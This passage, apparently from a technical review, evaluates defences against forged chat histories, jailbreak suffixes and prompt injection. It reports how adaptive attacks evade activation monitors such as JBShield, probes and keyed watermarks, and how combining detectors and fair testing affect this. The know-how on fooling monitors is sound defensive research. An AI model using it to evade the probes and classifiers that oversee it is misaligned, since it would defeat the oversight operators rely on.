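The likelihood ratio has no slack, so the average it allows per token keeps falling as a reply gets longer. With the threshold of 9.9 for twenty assistant turns, a 200-token reply must average less than 0.05 per token to avoid being flagged. However, this limits only how much more likely the text is under the candidate writer than under the model, so a reply that the forger had the model write would still pass.

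Self-report places no comparable limit on attackers. Claude Opus 4.5 detected none of the invented past turns when their writer had five genuine replies to imitate. Keyed hashes and seed checks are more robust because a forger who knows the method still lacks the secret they depend on.

### Attacks on activation monitors

In December 2024, Bailey and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks can defeat activation monitors, including density-based ones. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested whether a different design does better. The original JBShield flags a prompt only when its scores for harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak both exceed their thresholds. It had reportedly stopped every optimised suffix in one test on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar's suffixes kept one score low, and up to 53% of them obtained a harmful answer.

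The rebuilt JBShield detector measures how closely the activations align with the model's refusal direction for five tokens at each of three layers. It flags a prompt if these 15 numbers are far, by Mahalanobis distance, from those of both harmless and openly harmful prompts. Its AUROC was 0.99 against suffixes designed to beat the original JBShield. When the attacker instead knew everything about the new detector, the best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took 13 times as many steps.

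That test used only about 100 prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 14%. The attack was also narrow, because it still relied on optimised suffixes. The detector missed 21 of 50 prompts from PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite requests in natural language, even though PAIR wasn't aimed at this detector. A fluent attack that was also aimed at the detector might do better than 7%.

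Derya and Sunar attribute the detector's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, getting a harmful answer and avoiding detection. To get the answer, a suffix has to suppress refusal, but this moves the 15 numbers away from those of harmless prompts. An attacker who forges a refund promise doesn't have this conflict, because the promise contains nothing the model would refuse.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their own probes and write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". Their rolling-means probe missed 9% of short cyberattack requests and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 9% of the short requests and 21% of the rewritten ones. Another probe missed only 4% of the rewritten requests but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.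 Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request only once and without access to the probe scores, so an attacker with those scores might get more requests through.

Kulkarni reports more reassuring results for the detector that follows activations across turns. An attacker would have to suppress 80% to 90% of the movement in the adversarial turns to push the detection rate below 50%. At 30% suppression, the detector still caught 88% to 89% of attacks.

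Kulkarni simulated this attacker by moving the stored activation vector for each adversarial turn part of the way back towards the previous turn's vector. In the earlier toy conversation, the last step went from (4, 4) to (4, 10). With 80% suppression, the final vector would be at (4, 5.2), and the step would shrink from 6 to 1.2.

No one wrote a message that produces the altered vector, so the simulation can't show whether such a message exists or would still work as an attack. Kulkarni argues that so much suppression would undermine the attack, but did not test this. The simulation also moved each vector in only one direction. A real attacker might find a much smaller change that fools the classifier, or might be unable to write text that produces even the simulated change. So the 80% to 90% figure could be too high or too low, and Kulkarni lists as a limitation that the probe was not tested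 on text written to evade it. The figure is for an attacker who can alter only the adversarial turns. Kulkarni also simulated an attacker who could alter every turn except the first, which is closer to forging a whole history.

### Attackers without access

Even if forgers can't see the operator's activations or thresholds, keeping one probe secret gives little protection, because probes trained separately on the same model tend to find similar directions. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, tested this protection with harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B. The attackers could use the model freely but could not query the deployed monitor, so they trained their own probe and optimised against it. At a 1% false-positive rate, 93% of the resulting harmful replies escaped the deployed probe, compared with 75% when the attack ignored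 monitoring.

Aremu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that harmful replies push its activations towards a random direction derived from a secret key. Attackers who practised against a monitor with a different key escaped detection 37% of the time. Practising against four keys at once did not help, since only 6 of the 16 attacks (38%) that escaped detection with all four also escaped with a fifth. The fine-tuning lowered scores by about two percentage points or less on each of seven capability tests.

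The worst case is higher than 37%, because the same search method escaped the keyed monitor 68% of the time when it made no attempt to evade monitoring. For an attacker who can choose either approach, the fairer comparison is 68% with the key and 93% without it.

Attackers who don't have the model itself are at a greater disadvantage. When Aremu and colleagues developed attacks on a Mistral model and used them unchanged on Qwen, 12% to 32% of the attacks still produced harmful replies without a monitor. With the keyed monitor, 0.2% to 13% produced harmful replies that escaped detection. A website visitor who forges messages for a closed model may be in a similar position.

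These tests assume that the attacker never learns which replies the monitor flagged, but a chatbot that blocks flagged conversations reveals this at every attempt. For forged histories, an application that can keep a key secret could instead use it to sign its messages.

### Whether imitation costs the forger anything

A forgery that imitates genuine text might lose its effect. Derya and Sunar's results support this for harmful requests. Their attacks on the rebuilt detector got past the model's refusals about 95% of the time but rarely evaded detection at the same time.

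In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested a system that restricts which tools an agent may use, and also found that disguised attacks succeeded less often. With the defence on, ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 4.2% of cases, compared with 2.6% for instructions disguised as a routine, approved step. The researchers, who work for a security company, suspect that the disguise made the instructions less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow them.

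Attackers who forge assistant turns may not have to make an attack less effective to avoid detection. When Wang and colleagues had another model reword their insertions, detection changed a lot but resistance to the insertions hardly changed, so the wording that exposes a forgery isn't necessarily what makes it work. Imitation can even make an attack more effective. Ye and colleagues found that planted commands succeeded more often when the surrounding text sounded like a more trusted speaker.

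### Combining detectors

An attack on one detector may have little effect on another. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a suffix optimised against an activation probe on Qwen3-4B. With the probe's false-positive rate set at 5%, the suffix cut the share of planted instructions the probe caught from 100% to 47.5%. The share caught by a separate text classifier fell only from 62.5% to 60%.

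If the two detectors' misses were unrelated, at least one of them would catch 79% of the attacks. But the attacker optimised against only the probe, so the experiment doesn't show how well the pair would do against someone who targets both.

The rule for combining detectors also affects how easily an attacker can evade them. JBShield required both of its scores to be high, so an attacker had to lower only one. Flagging a conversation when either detector fires makes evasion harder but may nearly double the false alarms. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 0.09%, the target from the earlier example with one forgery in 1,000 conversations, each detector would need a rate of about 0.045%.

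Adding detectors also helps little if they share a weakness. Entropy, surprisal and a probe for unfamiliar style would probably all miss a forged reply that the model itself wrote, and summing their scores can only amplify an existing difference.

### What a fair test would require

A study of adaptive attacks should first state what the attackers adapted to. Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if the attacker uses output from the monitor, or from a copy of it, to create or select the attack. Gupta and Tembey call their strengthened attacks adaptive, but they adjusted them according to whether the model obeyed, and the attacker never saw a detector's score. Their AUROC figures therefore don't measure how well a detector resists someone trying to evade it.

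The attack must also work when there is no defence. In one of the three groups of tasks that Narisetty and colleagues used, the planted instructions never succeeded, with or without the defence, so results from that group can't be used to judge the defence. The same problem may affect the disguised attack, because a low success rate may be due to a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Researchers should report the strongest result from any attack they tried, including attacks not designed to evade the detector.

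Evaluators should also report how many attempts the attacker had. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in which planted instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A forger who can resend an edited history also has many attempts.

For the airline's assistant, a fair test could use genuine conversations to set the detector's threshold before any attack. Some forgers would be able to change a single reply, and others the whole history. Some would know only the method, while others would have the model, the threshold and the detector's score after each attempt. A forgery would count as a success only if the detector missed it and the assistant then acted on the false promise. The researchers would also run the same forgeries without the detector. They would report how many genuine conversations the detector flagged, since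 a defence can make a system less useful. The defence that Narisetty and colleagues tested cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27%.
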